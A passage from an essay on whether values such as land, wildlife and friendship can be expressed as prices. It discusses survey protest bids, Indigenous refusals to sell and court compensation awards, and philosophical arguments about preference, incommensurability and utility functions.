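Analysts must decide how to treat these answers before they can report an average. Suppose that, of 100 survey respondents, 70 would pay $50 on average, 12 give true zeros and 18 protest. The analyst can drop the protesters, count them as zeros, or impute a value by estimating what each would have paid, here $100.

| Treatment of the 18 protesters | Calculation | Mean WTP |
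|---|---|---|
| Drop them | $3,500 / 82 | $42.68 |
| Count them as zero | $3,500 / 100 | $35.00 |
| Impute $100 each | ($3,500 + $1,800) / 100 | $53.00 |

In a country of 100 million households, the gap between the lowest and highest figures comes to $1.8 billion, although both are based on the same answers. Analysts usually drop the protesters, but this isn't neutral if the analyst then applies the mean to the whole population, because it has the same effect as imputing $42.68 to each protester.

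Halstead, Luloff and Stevens examined all three treatments in *Protest Bidders in Contingent Valuation* (1992). Their data came from a New England postal survey about bald eagles, coyotes and wild turkeys, which asked whether people would give a stated sum each year to a private trust fund. Of 305 respondents, 207 bid zero, and 98 of these were protesters. Of the protesters, 63% wanted the money to come from taxes and hunting licences. The other 37% ticked a statement that the animal was important to them but that they "refuse to place a dollar value on it".

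Some economists argued for counting such answers as zeros. They held that people in a survey are judging a policy, including how the government would fund it, so anyone who dislikes the funding enough to refuse has given a genuine judgment of the policy. This seems right if the survey is meant to predict support for a particular plan, but it is much less convincing if a court wants to know what the public lost when the eagles died.

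Imputation requires predicting what a protester would have paid, usually from characteristics such as age, income and education. But when Halstead and colleagues tried to predict merely who would protest, their model correctly identified only 28% of the protesters. They concluded that imputed values would probably be close to the average of the other bids, in which case imputation would have much the same effect as dropping the protesters.

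Dropping the protesters makes the average too high if they value the good less than other people do, and too low if they value it more. Researchers cannot tell which from their answers. In the example, the average is too high if each protester would have paid $20, and too low if each would have paid $100. Halstead and colleagues looked for clues in what people had donated to wildlife in the previous year.

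| Group | Donated last year | Average donation | Would give from an imaginary $1,000 gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other respondents | 38% | $34.00 | $76 |
| Protesters on ethical grounds | 36% | $27.58 | $24 |
| Protesters about the payment method | 18% | $5.23 | $43 |

The ethical protesters were almost as likely as other respondents to have given real money, and on average they gave far more than the people who objected to the payment method. Yet they offered the least when the payment was hypothetical. There were only about 36 of them, so a few generous donors could account for the average. Still, the result suggests that people who refuse to price eagles may care about them and be willing to spend money on them.

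The effect of removing protesters also depends on the statistical model. Without them, the average bid in New England rose from $9.80 to $14.46. But in one version of the logit model, the mean fell from $20.43 to $15.77, because removing the protesters shifted the whole fitted curve. Halstead and colleagues therefore wrote that nobody can know the direction of the bias in advance, and advised researchers to report a range. The lower end would count protesters as zeros, and the upper end would assign them the other respondents' average or an imputed value. In the example, a range of $35 to $42.68 would still be too low if the protesters cared more than everyone else.

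In the German survey, excluding the zero-bid protesters made less difference, raising the four averages by only 4% to 8%. Excluding unusually high bids lowered them by 27% to 40%. Twenty people had entered numbers like 9999999. If they explained that they meant to show how much they cared, Frey and Pirscher cut the figure to the highest value elsewhere in the survey. A zero and a 9999999 can both come from the conviction that the animals are beyond price.

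Meyerhoff, Mørkbak and Olsen (2014), in *A Meta-study Investigating the Sources of Protest Behaviour in Stated Preference Surveys*, add that if some kinds of people protest more than others, excluding protesters skews the sample. Better statistics might correct some of that, but all three treatments assume that each protester has a price and has merely failed to report it.

### People who reject the trade itself

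Some respondents may have no price to name. In *Preferences, Information and Biodiversity Preservation* (1994), Spash and Hanley tried to find out how many. Interviewers in Scotland told members of the public that Crannoch Wood, a Highland pine forest with rare birds and pine martens, would be felled unless the public gave a trust enough money to buy it. They asked each person for the most they would give in a single payment. Later they asked whether wild animals have a right to protection and, if so, whether that right holds whatever it costs society. Other versions of the questionnaire asked about plants and trees, or about ecosystems.

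Of 198 respondents, 148 said that the right holds whatever the cost. Of these, 102 had still named a sum, and the other 46 (23.2% of the whole sample) had not. Spash and Hanley judged that these 46 had lexicographic preferences, meaning that no amount of money would make up for any loss of the wildlife. In theory, someone with such a preference should give everything they own to save the wood, or at least everything beyond what they need to live on, but these people appear in the data as zeros.

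Spash and Hanley regarded the 102 respondents as inconsistent and their answers as unreliable. They also mentioned a more charitable reading, which seems more plausible. A woman can believe that the state should protect the forest at any cost and still give £10 to a trust if the state won't protect it. Her £10 is a contribution to a shared effort, and nothing suggests that she would let someone cut down the forest for £11.

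Some of the 46 are also open to doubt. Thirty-one explained their zero by saying that the law should protect biodiversity and that people should not have to pay for it, which is partly another complaint about who pays. Respondents also paid nothing for saying that a right holds whatever it costs society. And 71% of the public were totally unfamiliar with the definition of biodiversity that the interviewers read out.

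Even if all 46 were sincere, they were defending a right that belongs to the animals or the forest. Such a right is closer to intrinsic value than to a relationship, and the questionnaire described the wood as hard for the public to reach. The iwi's refusal to treat the Whanganui as replaceable has a different basis, although a survey could record both as zero.

Veisten, Navrud and Valen (2006), in *Lexicographic preference in biodiversity valuation*, note that up to a quarter of respondents in earlier studies seemed to have lexicographic preferences, but that strict refusal is hard to distinguish from a very high value.

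Apparent refusals can also be shortcuts. *Lexicographic Preferences in Discrete Choice Experiments* (Campbell, Hutchinson and Scarpa, 2006) found that many respondents compared options only on the feature or features they cared about most. A respondent who always picks the option with the cleanest river may be refusing on principle to trade clean water for money, or she may just want to get through a long questionnaire. The quarter is therefore a rough estimate of how many people appear to refuse the trade in a survey, and it doesn't measure how many would still refuse if something were at stake.

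### People who name a price and doubt it

Contingent valuation assumes that people can express their feelings, beliefs and norms "within a single economic measure", as Brouwer, Powe and colleagues write in *Public Attitudes to Contingent Valuation*. They examined this assumption by inviting people who had completed a survey to discuss it in groups. In *I struggled with this money business*, Clark, Burgess and Harrison (2000) did something similar with people who had answered a survey about a nature conservation scheme on the Pevensey Levels, a wetland in southern England. According to Natural England, the government's conservation adviser, one aim of the survey was to study with researchers at University College London how people had arrived at their answers.

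The respondents doubted their own figures. They found it hard to judge the scheme's worth, in money or any other terms, and could not value it in isolation from similar schemes elsewhere in the country. A longer questionnaire might have helped with that. But they also felt that there was no common scale for money and what nature meant to them (incommensurability), and more information would not obviously remove that objection.

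They accepted that conservation involves hard economic choices but disputed that a survey is a democratic way to make them. They wanted local people to be able to discuss the decisions with scientists and policy-makers. Conversations like these cannot show how common such doubts are, but, like the German results, they suggest that some people who do answer share them, so removing the protesters does not leave a sample of people who are content to put a price on nature.

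Of the 313 people who remained in the Oder Delta estimates, 84% told Massenberg that feeling at home in the landscape was at least partly important to their choices, and 84% said the same of local culture and identity. So people with relational motives can state preferences that economists can turn into prices. However, agreeing with such statements is easy, and a majority endorsed each of the 17 motives on the list. When Massenberg tested whether motives explained people's choices, the two relational items were grouped with motives such as recreation and existence value, so the results do not show how much attachment to the place added to the price.

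The 37 protesters responded to a different list of statements. All of them said that distrust of the funding played at least some part, and 84% said the same about the view that money was not a suitable means. These figures are high partly because such answers had been used to classify them as protesters. The other answers are more informative: 78% agreed at least partly that the money should go to people in need now, and 73% that humans have a right to modify nature to suit their needs.

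The protesters do not sound like a group defending a sacred landscape, but some of them may have chosen the present landscape because it was their home. Massenberg points out that rewilding can threaten cultural identity in places where traditional farming has shaped the community. The list of statements the protesters could agree with included none about home or local identity.

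## Do people hold to these refusals when something is at stake?

Someone who refuses to put a price on an eagle in a survey gives up nothing, but the Yavapai people of Fort McDowell, Arizona, turned down a great deal of money when they refused to sell their land in the 1970s.

### The Yavapai and the Orme Dam

Since 1903, the Yavapai at Fort McDowell have lived on a small remnant of their ancestral land near where the Salt and Verde rivers meet. The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that builds dams, had wanted for decades to build one there. Espeland (1994) writes in *Legally Mediated Identity* that the Orme Dam would have flooded most of the reservation, including the tribal cemetery. She worked for the bureau for a year as a social analyst and also did fieldwork on the reservation.

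According to a local blog, People's Guide to Maricopa (2011), the government offered $33.5 million and 2,500 acres of other land. A blog is a weak source for this, but if the figure is right, the money came to about $84,000 for each of the community's roughly 400 people. The community voted 144 to 57 against selling in a 1976 referendum, according to *Fort McDowell Orme Dam Victory Days Pow Wow*, a page about the yearly celebration of the outcome.

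President Carter's administration cut the Orme Dam from its budget in 1977, but Cultural Survival, an Indigenous rights organisation, reports that Arizona's members of Congress had it reconsidered. In September 1981, nearly 100 Yavapai walked 32 miles to the state capitol in temperatures up to 110 degrees Fahrenheit. They called it the second Trail of Tears, after the winter of 1875, when soldiers drove their ancestors some 200 miles from a reservation the government had promised them forever. That November, the Secretary of the Interior announced that the dam would not be built.

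The Yavapai also objected to how the bureau had described them. A 1969 law required federal agencies to compare the effects of alternative plans. The law did not require a common scale, but Espeland argues that making these comparisons encouraged agencies to look for one. The bureau's framework treated the Yavapai as having interests to be weighed against other people's, and its assumptions contradicted how they understood themselves. A Yavapai teenager said, "The land is our mother. You don't sell your mother." In The Christian Science Monitor's *Orme dam and the Yavapai*, another member of the community said that his people would be no more if the dam went ahead. He was denying an assumption behind compensation, that those who lose the land will still be there afterwards, as the same people, to enjoy the money.

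This is much better evidence than a zero on a questionnaire, but it has limits. More than a quarter of the voters were willing to sell. People whose grandparents had survived the 1875 march also had good reason to distrust any government offer, and distrust alone could explain some of the votes against selling. The Yavapai were also willing to take money on other terms. The Native American Rights Fund reports that a later water settlement gave them 36,350 acre-feet a year and about $38 million. They accepted because the settlement included water for the reservation and did not require them to leave.

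Espeland also found that the dispute gave the Yavapai a stronger sense of their own history and helped them say more clearly what made them distinct. People often discover how much a friendship matters when they are about to lose it, and that doesn't make the friendship less real. Similarly, the change in the Yavapai need not mean that the bureau's proposal partly created the value it threatened.

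### Offers that make things worse

In *The Limits of Fungibility* (2003), Peter McGraw, Philip Tetlock and Orie Kristel asked people how they would respond to offers to buy everyday objects, and varied how the owner had acquired them. Offers for objects bought in an ordinary sale caused little trouble. When an object had come through a relationship, such as from family or a friend, people were distressed and named erratically high prices. Since the objects were ordinary, the difference came from the relationships. An economist who saw only the prices would have missed this and concluded that a few owners valued ordinary objects unusually highly.

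Tetlock calls exchanging something sacred for money a taboo trade-off, and choosing between two sacred things a tragic trade-off. In experiments he and four colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could either pay for a five-year-old boy's expensive transplant or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. In another version, he had to choose which of two boys would get the transplant. Participants respected the administrator when he thought for a long time about the two boys. They thought less of him when he took a long time to decide between a boy and the money, even if he ended up saving the boy.

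Ben would probably react the same way if he learned that someone had offered Ana $10,000 to end their friendship and she had taken a week to say no. She made the right choice, but she treated the friendship as something that might be for sale. This helps explain why some people object to a valuation question before considering any particular sum.

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and two colleagues presented hypothetical peace deals to people living in the middle of a conflict: 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Each deal required the respondent's own side to give up something important, such as land or the refugees' right of return. Some respondents read only that deal. Others read a version that added material benefits, such as money, or one in which the enemy also gave up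 something it held sacred.

Among the settlers, 46% said that giving up the land was never permissible. In all three samples, people who held the issue sacred in this way reacted to the added benefits with more anger and support for violence. The enemy's symbolic concession reduced their opposition, although it brought them no money. If these people had just had a very high price, the added benefits should have made them slightly more willing to accept, or at worst made no difference. In 2010, Morteza Dehghani and colleagues, including Atran and Ginges, found a similar backlash among a minority of Iranians who regarded their country's nuclear programme as sacred. Respondents in both studies had a real stake in the conflict, but the deals were hypothetical, so the researchers measured anger, not whether anyone would reject an actual treaty.

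Payment can also backfire when nothing sacred is involved. In 1993, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that the authorities were considering as a site for nuclear waste. When the interviewers did not mention compensation, 50.8% said they would accept the repository. When they added a yearly payment of between $2,175 and $6,525 per person, 24.6% did. The interviewers then raised the offer to those who had refused, and only one person changed their mind. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee call this motivation crowding-out, in which people who would have accepted the waste as a civic duty lose that reason once someone offers to pay them.

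### Absolutes that give way

Wolfenschiessen also gives a reason not to rely on such answers. The survey had found overwhelming resistance to a repository with compensation, but Frey, Oberholzer-Gee and Reiner Eichenberger reported in 1996 that the village voted for the repository in 1994, when the proposal came with substantial compensation. (Voters in the rest of the canton helped to stop the project a year later.) The package differed from the one in the survey, and the villagers had had another year to think about it, but the survey still did not predict their vote.

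Results on crowding-out are also mixed for blood donation. In a 2008 study, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson offered a small payment to Swedes who were considering becoming blood donors. The share of women who came forward fell from 52% to 30%, with no significant effect among men. But a 2013 review of field studies by Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim found that 18 of 19 rewards for giving blood increased donations. So money does not usually drive out other motives, and whether it does depends on what the payment seems to mean.

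Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner tested these absolutes directly in *How serious are expressions of protected values?* (2000). A protected value is one that a person says should never be traded for anything else, however large the benefit. Baron and Leshner asked people who held such values to think of cases in which the benefit would be large enough to justify a trade. People usually could, and many then withdrew the claim that the value was absolute. Many would also accept an action that threatened the value if the probability or amount of harm was small. Baron considers such absolutes overgeneralisations by people who have not thought about the hard cases.

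These findings seriously challenge the idea that up to a quarter of people have lexicographic preferences about nature. Anyone who did could not accept even a one-in-a-million risk to a forest in return for a new hospital. But accepting a small risk of a loss does not imply having a price for the certain loss. Suppose a mother drives her daughter to the shops to save $10 on groceries, with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash. Dividing the benefit by the probability gives $10 million, but nobody thinks she would sell her daughter for that. The calculation assumes that a slight risk to a child and the sale of a child differ only in probability. Baron and Leshner undermine the claim that these values outrank everything else however small the loss or risk, which is a stronger claim than that they are irreplaceable.

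Tetlock also found that some opponents of a market in human organs relented when they heard that it would save lives and that the poor would be protected. The new description presented the trade as bodies for lives instead of bodies for money. This could be ordinary moral reasoning, but it also means that a clever enough description can get people to agree to a trade they would reject if it were described differently.

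Refusals can also depend on bargaining power. In a 2009 study of simulated negotiations, Ann Tenbrunsel and colleagues found that issues the parties held sacred led to more deadlocks when they had good alternatives to a deal, but not when their alternatives were poor. People with poor alternatives may sell what they consider sacred, and their acceptance would not prove that they had always been willing to sell it.

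Few experiments attach a real cost to refusing. Gregory Berns and colleagues came closer in 2012, when they used an auction to offer people up to $100 for each statement they signed contradicting their stated beliefs. Participants sold some statements and kept others out of the auction. Giving up $100 is far less than giving up $84,000 and a new home, but the result shows that the same person can sell some convictions and refuse to sell others. Together, the experiments suggest that people often exaggerate when they say "never", but that some of their refusals are sincere enough to withstand a real offer.

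### What a court can put a figure on

Sometimes people lose something they would not have sold, and a judge has to decide how much compensation they receive. In Australia, Indigenous groups can hold native title, a set of rights to land under their own traditional laws and customs. If a government act damages those rights, the holders can claim compensation for economic loss and for cultural loss, meaning the harm to their connection with the land.

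The High Court of Australia first ruled on such a claim in 2019, in a case brought by the Ngaliwurru and Nungali Peoples of Timber Creek, a town in the Northern Territory. The University of Melbourne's *Northern Territory v Griffiths (Deceased) and Jones* explains that between 1980 and 1996 the territory had impaired or extinguished their rights through 53 land grants and public works. The courts valued the economic loss as a share of the land's market value. That share was 80% at trial and fell to 65% and then 50% on appeal. The award for cultural loss was 1.3 million Australian dollars at every stage.

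Kiefel, Bell and colleagues, who wrote the High Court's main opinion, describe the trial judge's reasoning. He first established the claimants' connection to the land under their own laws, then how the 53 acts had affected it. Some of the most telling evidence concerned a causeway that was not one of the 53 acts. A man had poured concrete over a place where the claimants believe an ancestral Dingo left its spirit under the rocks. One elder said he felt ashamed, as if he had done wrong himself, because other groups along the Dingo's route relied on his people to look after their part of it. He could no longer teach young men the full story, because they could not see the place.

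Since the harm spread in this way, the judge refused to value the land lot by lot. He took into account that settlers had already weakened the connection and that the claimants had no right to keep other people out. He called the assessment complex but essentially intuitive, and he did not use a formula to get from these findings to $1.3 million. The High Court of Australia's summary of the judgment, *Northern Territory of Australia v Mr A. Griffiths (Deceased) and Lorraine Jones* (2019), says that the court upheld the sum because it was not manifestly excessive or inconsistent with acceptable community standards.

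A much larger case followed in May 2026. The mining company Fortescue had mined iron ore since 2012 on the land of the Yindjibarndi people in Western Australia without their agreement. In *Yindjibarndi Ngurra Aboriginal Corporation RNTBC v State of Western Australia (No 2)*, Burley (2026) found that the mines had completely destroyed 124 heritage sites. One witness, Middleton Cheedy, said "the Mine is like a death for me" and described waiting at a railway crossing, watching trains carry his country away to be made into steel.

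The Yindjibarndi asked for $1 billion for cultural loss, while the state and the company proposed $5 million to $10 million. Burley awarded $150 million. He put the economic loss at about $100,000 because he valued the land by its freehold price rather than by the ore or the company's profits. He compared the case with Timber Creek and a claim over the McArthur River mine that another judge had decided earlier in 2026.

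| Case | Area of the claim | Cultural loss (Australian dollars) | Per square kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timber Creek | 1.27 km² | $1.3 million | $1.02 million |
| McArthur River | 130.7 km² | $60 million, before a deduction for an earlier agreement | $0.46 million |
| Yindjibarndi | 563 km² | $150 million | $0.27 million |

At the Timber Creek rate, the Yindjibarndi would have received about $576 million, which Burley rejected as excessive. The same rate gives $139 million for the 135 square kilometres of the mines alone. He used these figures only as points of comparison. In favour of a large award, he cited the untouched state of the land before 2012 and the Yindjibarndi's former right to exclude others from much of it. In favour of a smaller one, he cited the other country they still had and the possibility that they would get the mined land back by about 2100. A careful reader could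 infer little more from his reasons than that the sum he then named would be well above $10 million and well below $1 billion.

Such an award only partly reflects what the land was worth to its owners. It takes into account how much land they lost, for how long, and how close their connection to it had been. The High Court also describes the aim of compensation as restoring people to their former position "so far as money can do". But Burley based the amount on what the Australian community would consider fair, not on what the Yindjibarndi would have paid to stop the mine or accepted to allow it. He also excluded some of what mattered to them. He held that entering the land without permission, a serious breach of Yindjibarndi law, was not a cultural loss in itself, and he awarded nothing for the split in the community over whether to make a deal with the company.

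The award to the Yindjibarndi is better understood as redress for a wrong than as a price for what they lost. The Crown likewise paid redress to Whanganui Iwi without buying their river. A court that orders a drunk driver to compensate a dead child's parents is not putting a price on the child's life, and it would be odd to award the parents nothing because no sum could be enough. A judge who could compensate only measurable losses would have awarded the Yindjibarndi only $100,000.

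The Yindjibarndi had not objected to all payment, either. They argued that mining companies in the region typically pay traditional owners a royalty of around 0.5%. An anthropologist testified that Yindjibarndi elders saw taking the land without sharing the royalties as a breach of their own law of sharing. A royalty under an agreement would have acknowledged them as the owners, with the right to say no. Ginges and colleagues similarly found that what a payment implies about its recipients can matter as much as its size.

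No party has accepted the figure as final. The Yindjibarndi voted unanimously in July to appeal, according to Xinhua's *West Australian gov't to appeal Aboriginal compensation ruling against mining giant Fortescue* (2026), and Burton's *Australian Indigenous group appeals compensation ruling over Fortescue’s mining impact* (2026) reported in August that they had done so. The state announced its own appeal the same month, and Fortescue followed in September, according to McNamara's *Fortescue third to appeal against Federal Court’s native title compensation ruling* (2026). The state's attorney-general supported compensation but wanted clearer law to guide future negotiations. If the appeal courts provide a predictable rate, mining companies will be able to treat compensation, which is meant to repair a wrong, as a price they can budget for when they destroy sacred sites.

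## What is lost when such a value is written down as a preference?

When the people of Fort McDowell voted against selling their land, an economist could have accurately recorded that most of them preferred the land to the money. That record does not mention the belief that the land was a mother nobody would sell, or that without it they would no longer exist as a people. Whether anything is missing depends on what a preference is, and the best defence of preferences is that they already include these beliefs.

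### A preference can include everything

In ordinary speech, a preference is one consideration among several. If Ben is in hospital, Ana might say that she would prefer to stay at home on Sunday but ought to visit him. In this sense of the word, a list of her preferences will omit her sense of duty. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defended economists' use of the word in a 2012 book, thinks they use it more broadly, to mean a judgement that one option is better than another, all things considered. On his account, if Ana visits Ben because she thinks she ought to, she prefers visiting him, and her duty is already counted in that preference.

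Preferences can be unselfish under this definition, since people can rank options by love, by faith or by who they take themselves to be. The definition also doesn't equate preferences with choices, a view that Hausman (2005) rejects in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*. One reason to reject that view is that choices also depend on beliefs. A Yavapai voter who agreed to sell because he thought the government would flood the valley anyway may still have preferred the land to any sum of money.

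Erik Angner argues in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) that economists don't use the word "preference" this way and don't need such a definition. But the defence doesn't depend on economists agreeing with it, because anyone who hopes to learn people's values from their preferences is free to define preferences as broadly as possible.

The broad definition of preference, though, loses the distinction between sympathy and commitment that the economist Amartya Sen drew in *Rational Fools* (1977). If news of torture makes you sick, your concern is sympathy, and you will feel better when the torture stops. If the news doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, your concern is commitment. Sen writes that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare" (quoted in the blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments*, 2012).

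An economist who counts commitments as preferences can therefore no longer assume that people are better off when they get what they prefer. Yet economists do assume this, and Anderson (2001), in *Unstrapping the straitjacket of 'preference'*, observes that they use the concept of preference to explain behaviour and to define both welfare and rationality. In contingent valuation, they rely on the link to welfare when they add up what people would pay for a river and treat the total as a benefit to those people.

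The defence also shows less than it seems to, because loyalty and identity may have shaped a ranking without anyone being able to recover them from it. Similarly, the total on a restaurant bill includes any wine, but you can't tell from the total whether anyone ordered wine.

### Can every ranking be turned into numbers?

Surveys and reward models both turn rankings into numbers. To do this without distortion, they need a utility function, a rule *u* that gives each option a number so that *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*) exactly when the person likes *x* at least as much as *y*. Such a function exists if the ranking meets three conditions.

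- It is complete: given any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- It is transitive: if she likes *x* at least as much as *y*, and *y* at least as much as *z*, she likes *x* at least as much as *z*.
- It is continuous: if she prefers *x* to *y*, she also prefers anything close enough to *x* to anything close enough to *y*.

For a finite list of options, the first two conditions are enough. The numbers show only the order, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 describe the same ranking as scores of 1, 2 and 1,000. Unless the person also ranks gambles between the options, even a correct function does not show how much more one thing matters to her than another.

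Lexicographic preferences, which Spash and Hanley attributed to some of their Scottish respondents, can violate continuity. Suppose someone ranks outcomes by a river's health, which can be any number from 0 to 1, and considers money only to break ties. If the river's health is 0.5 either way, she prefers having $100 to having nothing. But she would give up the $100 to make the river even slightly healthier. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no utility function fits a ranking like this.

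Suppose there were such a function. At each level of health, an extra dollar would raise the person's utility, leaving a gap between her utility without the dollar and with it. Gaps at different levels could not overlap, because she always prefers the healthier river. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each level of health would have a fraction of its own. But Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so there would not be enough fractions for every level of health.

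This is less damaging than it looks, because the proof depends on infinitely fine differences in the river's health. Let *r* be 1 if the river is alive and 0 if it is dead, let *m* be the person's money in dollars, and let

*u* = 2*r* + *m*/(1 + *m*)

The money term gets closer to 1 as *m* grows but never reaches it. A living river with no money scores 2, while a dead river with a billion dollars scores just under 1. The same method works for any scale with steps, such as the six-level scale of water quality in the Mississippi survey, and in practice every scale has steps.

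A utility function therefore doesn't have to put a price on everything. The logit model in contingent valuation does so only because economists chose a formula in which every extra dollar has the same effect. With a different formula, they could represent a river that no sum of money would replace.

### Two lives and a small raise

Completeness is harder to defend. Suppose Ana is considering a good post abroad, where she would hardly ever see Ben, but staying would mean keeping her friends and a duller job. After weeks of thought she prefers neither. If the two lives were equally good, a small improvement to one should make her prefer it. The employer then adds $500 to the salary. Ana prefers the post with the extra $500 to the post without it, but she still doesn't prefer it to staying. So the two lives were not equally good, and since neither was better, they were incomparable.

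Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. The best-known version comes from Joseph Raz and concerns a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. (Raz and many others call such options incommensurable, but that word is also used for values that merely lack a common scale.)

The gap in Ana's ranking is between two particular lives, not between friendship and money in general. If the post abroad were as dull as her present job and paid $10 a year more, she would turn it down at once, even though friendship and money would be just as different in kind. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) makes the same distinction using bundles of apples and oranges.

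No single utility function can represent Ana's ranking. If one life had the higher number, she would prefer it, and if the numbers were equal, she would prefer whichever life came with the $500. In 1962, Robert Aumann showed that, under certain conditions, a single function can still match every preference a person does have, but it also orders the options that the person has not ranked. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem for rankings that include gambles by using a set of functions. One option counts as at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on every function in the set. A set for Ana might contain two functions, one giving more weight to friends and the other to work.

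| Option | More weight on friends | More weight on work |
|---|---|---|
| Stay near Ben | 8 | 5 |
| Post abroad | 5 | 8 |
| Post abroad with $500 more | 5.1 | 8.1 |

The raise improves the post on both functions, so Ana prefers having it. But with or without the raise, staying is better than going on one function and worse on the other, so she has no preference between staying and going.

Philosophers disagree about what such a gap is. Ruth Chang argues that the two lives may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. In her example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. Yet Mozart was clearly more creative than some bad sculptor, and we can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, from that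 one up to Michelangelo. Chang doubts that one small improvement could make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too.

John Broome and others think the gap comes from vagueness. "Better" has borderline cases, just as "bald" does, and it may be neither true nor false that staying is better for Ana. A third view is that one life is better and Ana doesn't know which. Wang rejects this view, using Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and looking after his mother. Even if the student had known exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him, he would still have found the choice hard.

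The set of functions fits parity and vagueness equally well, so it can't settle the dispute between them. If Ana instead doesn't know which function is right, it makes sense to average them, as one might average two forecasts. Staying and going then tie at 6.5, and the raise puts going ahead at 6.6. But if the lives are on a par, or if it is vague which is better, averaging attributes to her a preference she doesn't have.

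*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites empirical work that found people have incomplete preferences. These gaps will not show up in a questionnaire that makes people choose. If Ana has to pick one life, she will, and her answer will look just like a preference.

### The same ranking from love, habit or pressure

After Ben leaves hospital, Ana keeps visiting him every Sunday. She may do it because she loves him, out of habit, or because her family would think badly of her if she stopped. In each case she ranks visiting above staying at home. Sen thought that a person who had only one ordering for every purpose and no use for such distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". He also concluded that economists could not find evidence of commitment by observing choices alone and would need other sources, such as introspection and discussion.

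Sen himself proposed adding rankings of rankings. *Amartya Sen's commitments* gives the example of someone who likes lamb better than vegetarian food but wishes she didn't. She ranks the vegetarian's tastes above her own, and may order the vegetarian dish for that reason. In a later paper, *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality*, Sen went further and argued that people can follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even their unselfish goals. For example, Ana might help Ben move house because he has decided to move, although she thinks he is making a mistake.

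Hausman agrees with Sen that preferences are complex and that many factors influence choice. Sen wants economists to recognise several kinds of preference, while Hausman wants them to keep one kind and analyse what determines it. This disagreement makes little practical difference to anyone trying to learn what Ana values, because on both views they have to find out her reasons separately from her ranking.

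Rankings of rankings do not fully capture identity either. In the 1970s, the philosopher Charles Taylor distinguished weak evaluation, in which people weigh desires by convenience or by how much they want something, from strong evaluation, in which they judge some desires worthier than others. Suppose two smokers both wish they didn't want cigarettes. One wants to save money, and the other thinks it beneath her to be ruled by a craving. Both rank a non-smoker's desires above their own, but only the second is a strong evaluator. Taylor held that such judgements help make people who they are. Similarly, Ana might feel that dropping a sick friend would make her someone she despises, or she might merely find it awkward.

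These differences matter for predicting what someone will want in a new situation. In a 1993 book, Elizabeth Anderson argues that people value things in different ways, such as loving, respecting or using them, and not just to different degrees. She gives the example of someone who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson thinks such a person asks what she owes to her mother and to her friend, rather than comparing their value on a common scale.

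Suppose Ana were in this position and gave up Ben. If she was comparing weights, we could ask how many extra months of her mother's life would be worth a friendship. There may be no such number if she was thinking about what she owed, because she might owe her mother a rescue without owing her every additional month. Both accounts fit her choice equally well, but they support different predictions about her next one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give this as a reason for AI developers to study how people construct their preferences.

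Anderson draws a stronger conclusion, that it makes no sense to compare such goods at all. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, replies that a comparison needs neither a common unit nor a plan to maximise anything. A friendship is better than a stick of bubble gum, even if no unit measures both. Chang is right, but her reply shows only that such goods can be ranked. It doesn't help anyone work out from the ranking how Ana reasoned.

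### Refusing to rank

Raz thinks that ranking a friendship against money is incompatible with being a friend. Suppose, to use Chang's example, that a billionaire offers you a million dollars to end a friendship. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued that friends refuse such offers and resent the suggestion that they might accept, and that this response is part of what friendship is. But people often lose a friend by moving far away for a better-paid job, and nobody is indignant. In Raz's view, work and friendship are both parts of a life and may compete for a place in it, whereas taking the cash would treat the friend as being for sale.

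Raz inferred that a friend has to believe that friendship and money are incomparable. He argued that merely believing friendship is better would not explain why people refuse to give up a friend for money, because people should then be glad to buy friends, which they also refuse to do. In his view, someone who does compare the two makes no mistake but is incapable of having friends.

Chang finds this hard to believe. Judging that Eve's friendship is worth more than a dollar doesn't show that you can't be her friend. Incomparability is also symmetrical, so believing that friendship and money are incomparable can't express a higher regard for friendship. And the refusals fit a simple ranking. Someone who ranks avoiding a direct exchange first, having the friendship second and having the money third will refuse both to sell a friend and to buy one.

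Raz had already considered that ranking and conceded that friends' choices are consistent with it. He objected only that it does not represent their "actual valuations". So even if his argument shows that a friend can't make such a ranking, it doesn't rule out an observer inferring one. A biographer who learns that Ana turned down a post abroad can conclude that Ben mattered more to her than the salary, without asking her to compare them.

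But an interviewer who asks Ana to choose between Ben and $10,000 is asking her to do what Raz thinks a friend won't do. If she refuses, she may be showing what Ben means to her, so it would be a mistake to treat her refusal as missing data. Raz's argument is therefore a bigger problem for stated preferences than for revealed ones. An interviewer could avoid the insult by asking about jobs and house moves, which Raz thinks can legitimately compete with a friendship. But if someone then used her answers to calculate a price for the friendship and offered it to her, she would have the same reason to be indignant.

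Chang also has a better description of what friends believe. She calls a friendship "emphatically better" than a sum of money if it is better than that sum and would stay better however much money were added. This need not be true of every friendship. She gives the example of a distant, slightly forced friendship with the local butcher, which she would not rank above a million dollars' worth of goods. The formula with the living and the dead river has the structure of emphatic betterness, so a utility function can represent the conviction that Ben is beyond price. But the function has to refer to Ben in particular, because one that depended only on how many friends Ana had would make Ben and the butcher interchangeable.

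### Choices that change the chooser

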